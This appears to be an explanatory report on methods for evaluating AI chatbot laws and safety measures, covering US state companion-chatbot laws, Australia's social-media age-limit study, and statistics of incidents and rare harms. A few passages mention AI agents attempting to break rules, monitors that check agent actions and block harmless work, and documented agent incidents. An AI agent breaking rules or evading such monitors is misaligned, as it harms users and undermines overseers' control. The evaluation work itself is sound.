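New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025). Oregon's and Washington's will follow on January 1, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. WashU Law lists July 1, 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska, and National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026) gives the same date for Georgia.

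Idaho borders both Oregon and Washington, so it could serve as their control for the first half of 2027. Oregon and Washington will both require chatbots to remind minors that they are talking to an AI, every three hours in Oregon and every hour in Washington. Comparing minors in the two states could show whether more frequent reminders help, although the laws differ in other ways. For example, Washington's crisis rules also cover self-harm related to eating disorders.

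California's law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) bars a company from offering one without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. It must also send a reminder at least every three hours to users it knows are minors, telling them to take a break.

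From July 1, 2027, companies must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The law allows them to include nothing else, so the reports will not contain the user numbers needed to calculate a rate, or data on what users did after a referral. If referrals rose, the cause might be more users, more distress or a more sensitive classifier. An evaluator could not use these reports for a difference-in-differences estimate, because the first will cover 2026, when the law was already in force, and they will not include figures from other states.

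California has also already changed its law through a second act, which deletes the duties towards known minors, as CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) shows. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that most of its much stricter requirements for children start on July 1. California will therefore have no break-reminder requirement for minors for six months. Companies preparing for the stricter rules have little reason to switch the reminders off during that gap, so evaluators probably can't use it to study what happens when they stop. New York will add its own restrictions on January 1, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). That leaves 2026 as the only full calendar year in which to study either state's original law on its own.

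A bigger problem is that companies may apply one state's rule everywhere, because running a single version of a chatbot is simpler. In the earlier example, harm would then fall by 10 in both groups of states, and the estimate would be (−10) − (−10) = 0. A legislature might then repeal a law that had protected people across the country. To rule this out, evaluators need records of which safeguards each company used in each state.

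States that pass chatbot laws may also act in other ways, such as suing companies or running school campaigns. The Associated Press reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to children and deception of adults. If the states that sue tend to be those with chatbot laws, evaluators could attribute the lawsuits' effects to the laws. States without chatbot laws, which are needed as controls, may also become scarce. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills as of August 2026, and a federal law would leave no untreated states.

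### Building a comparison for one state

No single state closely resembles California. The synthetic control method combines several states into a weighted average that matches California's record before its law, then uses the same average to estimate what would have happened afterwards. The effect in year t is

Y_1t − Σ w_j Y_jt

where Y_1t is harm in California, Y_jt is harm in comparison state j, and w_j is that state's weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With the invented figures below, the best match is 60 percent of state A and 40 percent of state B.

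| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (law in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| State B | 40 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Weighted average | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| California | 52 | 50 | 43 |

The estimated effect is 43 − 48 = −5. The key assumption is that the weighted average would have kept matching California without the law. This is more convincing if the two matched closely over many periods, because a match over only two could be luck. A match may be impossible, since no average of states with rates below 50 can reach 52.

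Researchers can check the result by repeating the calculation for each comparison state as if it had passed the law in 2026. If California's gap is the largest of 20 states, the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. A study of California's law would have to exclude New York from the comparison, because New York's law started first, and drop Oregon and Washington from 2027 on.

### A petition site that tested before it launched

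*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) shows how these methods work on a real AI rollout. The petition site Change.org released an AI petition-drafting tool in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, but in Australia only in late December. The study uses this delay as a natural experiment. It is a fairly good one because the delay was due to internal logistics and trends in the four countries had been roughly parallel before. The tool is a product feature rather than a safety measure, but a company could introduce a safeguard in the same way.

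The median petition was 110 words long before the launch, and the tool added about 54 words. Raters judged petitions from after the launch to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3), so there was no sign that better writing won more support. A synthetic control analysis that added New Zealand and India gave similar results.

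Change.org staff confirmed the launch dates, but some users had the tool earlier. For 26 weeks before the full launch, the company ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. Corpus and colleagues didn't know who had the tool during those weeks, or how many people did, so they left the whole period out of their analysis.

If half of users already had the tool, counting those weeks as "before" would have hidden half of the effect of full access. But leaving those weeks out meant comparing the launch with a period at least six months earlier, so trends had to stay parallel for longer. Anyone evaluating a crisis safeguard would face the same choice unless the company disclosed who had it on each date.

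Although the study collected 1.5 million petitions, it covered only four countries, which also makes its results less certain. The share of petitions with at least ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points. The p-value for this drop was 0.001 when the researchers treated months as the independent units, but 0.074 when they used countries. The second p-value is more cautious and fits the design better because the tool became available country by country.

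The study also shows how a before-and-after comparison of the same people can mislead. Among people who wrote one petition before getting access to the tool and another after, the share that received a comment fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, and the odds fell by 25 percent. Corpus and colleagues interpret this as a sign that access to AI was associated with worse outcomes. But the odds also fell, by about 18 percent, among people who wrote both petitions without access. The difference between the two declines is small and could easily be due to chance. Most of the drop probably occurred because people who do well the first time tend to do less well the second, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

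### When there is no comparison group

If a company launches a safeguard worldwide on one day, no untreated places remain. Evaluators can then use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃D_t(t − T) + ε_t

Here t counts months, T is the month the safeguard starts, and D_t is 0 before T and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before the safeguard starts. β₂ is the immediate change in level when it starts, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

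Suppose harm has been falling by 0.5 cases a month and stands at 40 cases when the safeguard starts. A year later it is 30. The old trend would have brought it to 34, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 4 cases, not 10. That reduction might consist of an immediate drop of 1 case and an extra fall of 0.25 cases a month.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. The second condition is hard to meet if a company launches a safeguard together with a new model. One check is to run the same analysis on an outcome the safeguard shouldn't affect. If complaints about billing also drop when the safeguard launches, users may simply have become less likely to report problems. Another check is to try false start dates and see whether "effects" appear there too.

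Simpler before-and-after comparisons can fail badly, as an analysis of self-driving cars shows. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 75 incidents from a database built largely on media reports. They compared the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. They expected eight of the events to reduce risk, but four of those were followed by increases, three by decreases and one by no clear change. None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

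This doesn't show that half of the measures backfired. The database has about 0.6 incidents a month, or between three and four in each six-month window. If four incidents fall at random into two equal periods, all four land in the first one time in sixteen, so even the effect of a measure that stopped every incident could be hard to distinguish from chance.

This method also cannot separate the effects of events that happen close together. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and the company suspended testing within nine days. The fatal crash therefore appears to have reduced risk by 0.68 standard deviations, the same as the estimated effect of the suspension.

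The database also partly measures news coverage. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, the measured risk rose by 0.37 standard deviations because reporters wrote more about it. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions, and Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. These reports track collisions far better than the database does, but the number fell mostly because Cruise's cars were off the road. An evaluation would need collisions per mile to show whether a safety measure made driving safer.

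A statistically significant result can be weak evidence too. In a separate analysis of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found a significant fall in risk after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. They adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, but the database held very few deepfake incidents at the time. They also had no comparison group to show whether risk would have fallen anyway.

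### Either side of a cut-off

Some measures apply only above a certain score, age or size. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it. Suppose a classifier gives each conversation a risk score from 0 to 1, and the chatbot shows a crisis message at 0.80 or higher. Users who score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, but only the second group sees the message. The effect at cut-off c is

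lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

where X is the score and Y is the outcome. The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cut-off from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. If 1.0 percent of users just above 0.80 later harm themselves and 1.2 percent of those just below do, the estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points.

The method assumes that without the message, the risk of harm would change smoothly around 0.80. It fails if people can control which side they land on. Researchers check for this by looking for an unusual number of cases just below the cut-off, and by testing whether earlier characteristics, such as age or past use, change abruptly there. Since users can't see their scores, a crisis classifier should do well on the first check. But scores change with every conversation, so the analyst should group users by their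 first score close to 0.80 and keep them in that group even if they see the message later.

The result applies only to people near the cut-off, so it can't show whether the message helps someone who scores 0.99. Age limits allow similar comparisons, and researchers are using this method to study Australia's age limit for social media. Results from an age cut-off of 18 would be harder to interpret, because many other things change when people become adults.

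Thresholds for computing power are much less useful. Some AI laws place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Few models exceed such thresholds, and even fewer are close to them. With three models just above the line and three just below, one bad release could decide the result.

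Developers also choose how much computing power to use. A company that wants to avoid the duties could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and improve the model in ways that the count doesn't fully capture, such as letting it reason longer when it answers. The models just below the threshold would then come disproportionately from developers trying to avoid regulation. If those developers were less careful about safety, their models would cause more incidents, and the law would appear to work even if its duties had no effect.

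## Australia's two-year study of its social media age limit

The closest working precedent for a multi-year evaluation of an AI safety measure is Australia's study of its social media age limit. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, and children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people who aren't logged in. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), enforces the law and is following thousands of families for two years to inform a review that the law requires.

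### Surveys, phones and school records

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) sets out the design. Before the law began, 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 answered a survey, as did one parent of each. eSafety is surveying them again 3, 6, 12 and 24 months after the start date, although it invited only some families to the three-month survey, to avoid tiring the rest. The questions cover accounts, online harm, sleep, psychological distress, family conflict and the use of AI chatbots.

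| Survey | Dates | Parent-child pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | November–December 2025 | 4,121 |
| 3 months | March–April 2026 | 1,021 (part of the sample) |
| 6 months | June–July 2026 | 1,300 to 3,000 expected |
| 12 months | November–December 2026 | 750 to 1,000 expected |
| 24 months | November–December 2027 | 450 to 560 expected |

People remember their screen time badly, so eSafety also asked 3,036 of the families to let an app record how the child used their phone. Parent and child both agreed in 940 families, 318 installed the app, and 127 were still using it at the end of May 2026. To protect privacy, the app doesn't record which websites a child visits, so it can't detect when a child who loses a TikTok account watches TikTok in a browser instead. This is a likely response to the law.

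With permission, eSafety will also link survey answers to school test results (443 children so far) and to records of medical care and prescriptions (283). More families were interested, but many never completed the extra form that the record holders require. eSafety plans to ask again in later surveys.

eSafety also wrote down in advance how it expected the law to work. Platforms remove accounts, children spend less time on those platforms, they see less harmful material, and eventually their wellbeing improves. This helps evaluators interpret a disappointing result, because they can see which step failed. eSafety thinks some of the later steps could take five to ten years, so a two-year study can't test the whole sequence.

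### Nobody to compare with

The law took effect across Australia on the same day, so no group of under-16s was left outside it. eSafety accepts that it will struggle to separate the law's effects from normal adolescent development and wider social trends. It expects stronger evidence that the law contributed to a change than that the law alone caused it.

Children tend to open more accounts as they get older, which can hide a real effect of the law. If the same children had as many accounts in 2027 as in 2025, the law might have prevented a rise. An analyst could allow for this by comparing 13-year-olds in late 2026 with children who were 13 in late 2025, but a popular new app or a change in parents' attitudes to phones would still affect that comparison.

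The time of year can also affect the results. Children reported doing more homework three months after the law began, but this may partly be because the baseline survey overlapped with the summer holidays. The 12- and 24-month surveys should largely avoid this problem because they take place in the same months as the baseline.

The baseline may also have been slightly late. The government's publicity campaign started in October 2025, and HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year* dates Meta's first removals to 4 December, when some families may still have been answering. If some accounts were already gone when families answered, the study will underestimate the fall in accounts.

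To make up for the missing comparison group, eSafety plans to compare children who complied with the law with those who didn't. This comparison is open to selection bias. Suppose 1,000 children have accounts when the law begins. Of the 600 heavy users, 20 percent are distressed, compared with 10 percent of the 400 light users. Heavy users try harder to stay, so 80 percent of them keep an account, while only 30 percent of light users do. Suppose also that losing an account has no effect on distress.

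| | Kept an account | Lost their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 480 | 120 |
| Light users | 120 | 280 |
| Distressed | 108 of 600 (18%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

An analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that losing an account cuts distress by more than a quarter. Adjusting for earlier use would correct the estimate in this example, because use is the only difference between the groups. Real families differ in many more ways. For example, parents who close a child's accounts may also enforce bedtimes. Comparing each group's change since the baseline would still rely on the parallel-trends assumption.

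The law also affects children who keep their accounts if their friends leave. One parent told eSafety about a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law began and enjoyed being off it, but went back because friends were still there or had returned. Comparing children who complied with those who didn't can't measure the effect of a whole class leaving together.

A better comparison was possible even though the law applied nationwide. Platforms couldn't check every account on the first day, so checking accounts in a random order over several months would have given researchers a staggered trial.

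### One family in eight

eSafety expects about half of the sample to drop out at each survey. These losses compound. Half of 4,121 is about 2,060 families at six months, half of those is 1,030 at 12 months, and half again is 515 at two years, or one family in eight. The three-month survey doesn't count as a halving because most families weren't invited.

After two years, many of the children still in the study will have turned 16. The law will then apply only to those who were aged 10 to 13 at the baseline, about 290 children if ages are evenly spread. The three-month results cover 803 children under 16, enough to estimate a figure such as 42 percent to within about 3.4 percentage points. With 290 children, the margin of error grows to about 5.7 points.

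Dropout will also be very uneven. The fieldwork contractor recruited some families from Life in Australia, a panel whose members it had chosen at random, and the rest from commercial panels that don't select people at random. Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the contractor's technical report, predicts that 78 percent of the families from the random panel will still be answering after two years, but only 8 percent of the others.

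The contractor invited every family from the Life in Australia panel to the three-month survey, and 475 took part. If 96 percent took part, as the contractor had predicted, about 495 of the original pairs (12 percent) came from the panel. If its other predictions also hold, about 57 percent of the pairs remaining at the end will come from the panel. The average family could therefore be quite different in the last survey than in the first. eSafety's three-month results avoid this problem by comparing only families who answered both surveys, but families who stay may still differ from those who leave.

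At these rates, 780 of every 1,000 families recruited from the random panel would still be in the study after two years, more than eSafety expects to keep from its whole sample of 4,121. eSafety judged that a large random sample would be too expensive and impossible to recruit before the law began. Planning the study earlier would have solved the timing problem but not the cost. Even so, an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better with a smaller sample of people who are likely to stay.

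### The first three months

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results for children aged 10 to 15. All the changes below are statistically significant at the 0.01 level.

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
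| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use (users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell more than use, partly because children can watch videos without logging in. For example, the share with a YouTube account dropped from 33.2 to 23.3 percent, while the share using YouTube fell only from 78.0 to 73.6 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. Children's sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing and distress didn't change detectably, and 65.4 percent said the law had made no difference to them.

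Most children who had accounts before the law still had one. When eSafety asked why, half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1 percent said that their account listed them as 16 or older. Only 7.4 percent had used software that hides their location. The first step in eSafety's expected sequence had therefore mostly not happened, so the results provide very little evidence about whether closing children's accounts is good for them.

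Even a substantial benefit would be hard to detect at this stage. If losing all their accounts improved children's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and one child in ten lost them, average wellbeing would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that in a before-and-after comparison would take about 16,000 children, nearly four times the baseline sample, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between each child's two scores.

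The fall in accounts could also be smaller than it looks. Children now know they aren't supposed to have accounts, and eSafety warns that people may give a regulator the answers they think are acceptable. Any child who hid an account in the second survey would make the law look more effective than it was. The rise in parents who were unaware of their children's accounts is consistent with more children hiding them, but some parents may have assumed that the law had worked.

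The chatbot question could show whether children who leave social media turn to AI companions instead. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. But the question covered assistants and companions together, so children could be using chatbots more for homework and confiding in them less, with no change in overall use.

Platforms' own figures are much more flattering. Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March 2026. eSafety pointed out that this figure counts accounts, not children who lost access. One child can have several accounts and open new ones. eSafety also saw no discernible drop in the number of harms under-16s reported to it.

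Enforcement has since become stricter. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports that Meta had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by December 2026. HeadTopics reports that about half of those removals came after July and that parliament has doubled the maximum fine. The 12-month survey will therefore test a stronger version of the law than the three-month survey did.

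### A test at the sixteenth birthday

A separate team's paper, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026), used regression discontinuity to compare teenagers on either side of the age limit. The team recruited 436 teenagers before the law began and followed up 408 of them three months later. They found no detectable jump in social media use at age 16.

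This is very weak evidence that the law failed. The estimated effect on the share using social media every day was −5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −92 to 83, which covers almost every possible result. The researchers had planned for 450 participants, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 90 percent daily use on one side of the cut-off and 45 percent on the other. The study would probably have missed a drop from 90 to 70 percent, which would be a big success for the law.

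The study's actual statistical power was even lower because almost a third of participants were 12 or 13, too far from the cut-off to help. The plan had assumed an even spread of ages between 14 and 18. The main estimate used only 87 teenagers, 49 below the age limit and 38 above it. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would require roughly 6,700 teenagers as close to their sixteenth birthday as those 87. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the study was underpowered and recommend recruiting more people aged 14 to 18.

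The published averages allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate that uses more of the sample. Daily social media use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 or 15 at follow-up, and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 or over. The difference between these changes is −18 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. For daily use of the restricted platforms alone, where the law should matter most, the same calculation gives only −8 points, which is smaller than its margin of error of about 13 points. The two age groups might also have changed differently without the law.

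eSafety could make a similar comparison with more people. Its three-month survey included 218 teenagers aged 16 or 17, but its report leaves them out and compares under-16s only with their earlier selves. Older teenagers aren't a perfect control group, since they may use an app less if their younger friends have left, but they would help to separate the law's effects from the season and national trends.

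Comparisons at 16 are also weaker because other things change at that age. In Australia, 16 is the age of consent in most states, the age at which teenagers can get a learner's licence, and a common age for leaving school or starting its senior years. Barnes and colleagues also found a jump in socioeconomic status at the cut-off, which the law can't have caused. The study also can't measure the law's effect on young children who might now grow up without an account, though the researchers suspect the law could help them most.

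The study's descriptive results are more useful, and they support eSafety's findings. More than 85 percent of participants under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 23 and 40 percent of participants, depending on age, reported spending less time with AI companions since the law began, while 8 to 12 percent reported spending more. These figures reflect teenagers' own impressions of how their habits changed, but they don't suggest a general move from social media to AI companions.

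### The regulator as evaluator

eSafety funds and leads the evaluation of a law that it also enforces. It might want the law to look successful, or it might want to blame the platforms if it isn't. Its report attributes the slow start mainly to poor age checks while its investigators are building cases against some of the same companies. The survey supports this explanation, since half of the children who still had accounts said nobody had asked their age. But some of the accounts listing an age of 16 or over probably belong to children who lied about it.

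eSafety has put several protections in place. Its research team works in a separate division from the staff who enforce the law. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helps design the study, and 11 outside experts advise on it and review the reports. Written agreements allow the academics to run their own analyses and publish the results without eSafety's approval. eSafety may check their drafts for factual errors and confidential information, but it can't stop publication.

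The right to publish is probably the most valuable of these protections, because a published paper is harder for a regulator to ignore than advice. The main gap is that eSafety won't release even anonymised survey data to the public, so outsiders who doubt a result can't rerun the analysis.

Having the regulator in charge has advantages, because eSafety can use its own complaints data and act on early findings instead of waiting for the final report. For instance, eSafety responded to the drop in parents' awareness by encouraging families to talk more openly. Acting on results during the study also changes what the study is measuring, so evaluators need to record the date of each action.

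### Laws that spread before the results

The study may finish too late for the review it is meant to inform. The review must take place within two years of the law's start, by December 2027. The last survey runs in November and December 2027, and eSafety expects to publish its final report in early 2028. Unless the reviewers wait, they will have to rely mainly on the 12-month results. In early December 2026, the project's website, *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, still had no findings from after the three-month survey.

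Other governments have moved faster than the study. Barnes and colleagues report that France's National Assembly passed a bill for an age limit of 15, and that Britain announced plans for a limit of 16 in June 2026, a month before eSafety published its first results. Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia were considering similar laws. After the first results showed that most children were still using social media, the Australian government defended its law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

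It can be reasonable for governments to act before the results are in if waiting would expose children to serious harm, particularly when the main benefits could take a decade to appear. But governments that copy the law could help test it. eSafety is publishing its questionnaires, so researchers in Britain could ask British children the same questions before an age limit takes effect there. Australia could then use those children as a comparison group not subject to an age limit, and Britain would have the baseline it needs to evaluate its own law.

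## Choosing outcomes, including harms too rare to count

A government evaluating a safety measure has to choose which outcomes to track before the measure takes effect, because nobody can collect a baseline afterwards. Deaths, injuries and large thefts matter most, but they are often too rare for a study to detect a change in them. Warnings shown and rules broken are easier to count, but a safety measure can improve those numbers without protecting anyone.

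In a good study, researchers therefore measure several steps between the safeguard and the harm, and choose one in advance as the main outcome. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 0.05 threshold, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the safeguard does nothing.

### From the safeguard to the harm

The table applies the same five questions to a chatbot's crisis safeguard and to a monitor that checks what AI agents do.

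| Question | Crisis safeguard | Who has the data | Agent monitor | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company apply it? | Share of crisis chats in which the message appeared | Developer | Share of agent actions checked | Developer or business customer |
| Did behaviour change? | Users who contacted a helpline or a friend | Helplines, users | Attempts to break rules per 1,000 tasks | Developer or business customer |
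| Did near misses fall? | Suicidal crises that ended without injury | Users, families, crisis services | Dangerous actions stopped just in time | Developer or business customer |
| Did harm fall? | Self-harm and suicide | Hospitals, coroners | Stolen data, damaged systems, lost money | Victims, insurers, police |
| What did it cost? | Needless warnings, users who left, loss of privacy | Developer, users, rival apps | Harmless work blocked, staff time, loss of privacy | Business customers |

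If self-harm doesn't fall, the earlier steps help explain why. The message may have failed to appear, which is an engineering problem. It may have appeared without persuading anyone to call, in which case the company could try different wording. If more people called but just as many came to harm, the regulator should look at what the helplines offer, or at whether the callers were the people most at risk. eSafety's written account of how Australia's age limit should work serves the same purpose.

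No single organisation can trace what happens from a chat to an injury. The developer knows that a crisis message appeared but not that the user reached a hospital the next morning, and the hospital doesn't know about the chat.

Evaluators should also avoid measuring harm with the safeguard itself. If the treated group has a more sensitive crisis classifier, the company will detect more crises there even if both groups have the same number. Hospitals record crises the same way for both groups. A company without access to hospital records can run one unchanged classifier over stored conversations from both groups.

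### What the safeguard costs

Even an accurate monitor can block a lot of harmless work if harmful actions are rare. If agents take a million actions, 100 of which would do harm, a monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless ones will stop 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a person needs five minutes to check each case, reviewers will spend about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for every harmful action caught, and customers may switch the monitor off as a result.

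A safeguard can look effective because users move to a less protected service. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users harm themselves each year. The company adds a safeguard, and 200 of these users find it annoying, switch to an app without one, and harm themselves anyway. The company counts 800 cases and announces a 20 percent fall, but hospitals still treat 1,000 people.

Short studies can also misjudge how much a safety measure hurts the company. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. It describes a Facebook experiment that removed some of the rules against low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4 percent more content. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A manager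 who looked only at the first month would have concluded that the rules reduced activity, when in the long run they increased it.

The experts thought such reversals were rare overall but more common for changes to content quality, which many safety measures resemble. They warned that published examples probably exaggerate the problem, because reversals make interesting papers.

A company can't show that a safeguard has no drawbacks for users just by finding "no significant difference", because small studies seldom find significant differences. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for safety claims, and the same tests work for claims about drawbacks. Researchers set the largest loss they would accept, such as 2 percent fewer completed tasks, and then check whether the data rule out anything worse. A confidence interval from a 1.5 percent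 loss to a 0.5 percent gain supports the company's claim, but one from a 6 percent loss to a 5 percent gain doesn't, although neither result is statistically significant.

### Why reported incidents can rise while harm falls

The number of incidents that a regulator hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported

A safety measure is supposed to change the second term, but the other two rarely stay constant. In this invented example, a law requires companies to adopt a safeguard and report serious incidents.

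| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 15 million |
| Harms per million users | 40 | 20 |
| Actual harms | 400 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 180 |

The safeguard has halved the risk to each user, but reports have more than quadrupled. A newspaper could fairly call this a record year for AI incidents, and a legislator might conclude that the law had failed.

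Dividing by the number of users gives 4 reports per million before the law and 12 after, which still wrongly suggests that harm rose, because the share of harms reported has changed. One solution is to start the reporting duty a year or more before the safeguard, so that companies are used to reporting by the time the comparison begins. If the safeguard then starts at different companies on different dates, they will all be reporting under the same rules.

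Evaluators can also compare two independent sources to estimate what share of incidents is reported. If companies report 100 incidents, hospitals record 60, and 30 appear on both lists, then companies reported half of the incidents that hospitals recorded. If companies also reported half of the incidents that hospitals did not record, there were about 200 in total. But serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

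Public incident databases don't record how much AI systems are used, and the share of incidents that gets reported varies. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Companies' own monitoring had detected 24, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had exposed the other 456. In 87.5 percent of the internally detected cases and 5.3 percent of the rest, the paper found at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor systems in use.

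Mumtaz and colleagues warn that selection bias may weaken this apparently strong evidence for internal monitoring. The database probably misses many problems that companies found and fixed before anyone outside noticed. For example, companies might find 1,000 failures and outsiders 500. If 24 of the first group and 456 of the second became public, outsiders would have found 95 percent of the failures in the database, although companies had found two-thirds of all failures. The researchers add that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that 24 cases is a small sample.

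The comparison is also partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues judged whether a company had complied with the monitoring requirement by searching for words about monitoring and looking at how the incident came to light. A company that detected an incident itself was therefore more likely to be counted as compliant. Researchers can use the 480 incidents to learn what kinds of failure occur, but not to measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

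The number of incidents also depends on which ones researchers include. Mumtaz and colleagues started with 1,365 records and excluded scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, among others. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, wanted to know whether anyone had stopped the system involved, so he kept 1,213 of about 1,400 incidents. He found that nobody had in about 80 percent of cases.

Companies that disclose more can look more dangerous. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts are very weak evidence of whose agents behave worse. A law that punished companies according to such a list would encourage them to publish less.

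Drug regulators have dealt with voluntary reports of side effects for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is. AI regulators could adopt the same rule. Individual reports are still valuable because one well-documented case can reveal a new kind of failure.

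### When nothing has happened yet

A company may say that a safeguard has run for a year without a serious incident. How reassuring this is depends on how many people used the system and how carefully the company looked for incidents.

If each of n users has the same chance p of serious harm, and their outcomes are independent, the probability of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

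(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if no events occur in n trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A year without an incident among 3,000 users therefore rules out annual rates above about 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes a year without an incident among 300,000 users.

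*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which researchers try to provoke harmful replies. A model that passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test, could still fail up to 0.57 percent of the time, or about once in 174 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59 percent of the time.

Even this limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the two sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A model could pass every test prompt and still fail often on requests the test leaves out, so a perfect score sets no upper limit on harm in real use unless there is another reason to think the test prompts resemble real requests. This is another argument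 for studying deployed systems.

Undetected harm also weakens the conclusion. If a company learns of only one serious incident in ten, the limit rises from 3/n to 30/n. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries: if people rarely report anything, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a city has no crime. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they followed and for how long before accepting a claim of zero events.

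The rule of three also can't show that the safeguard worked. That takes a comparison group in which some harm occurs.

### Seventy events

The sample-size formula for a trial becomes much simpler when harm is rare, because p(1 − p) is then almost equal to p. If a safeguard halves the rate from p to p/2, the number of users needed in each group for 80 percent power is

n = 7.85 × (p + p/2) ÷ (p/2)² ≈ 47 ÷ p

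The group without the safeguard will then have about n × p = 47 events, and the group with it about half as many, for a total of about 70. This total is the same however rare the harm is, but the rarer the harm, the more people researchers have to follow before 70 events occur.

| Yearly rate without the safeguard | User-years per group to detect a halving | User-years without an event to rule out a higher rate |
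|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 470 million | 30 million |

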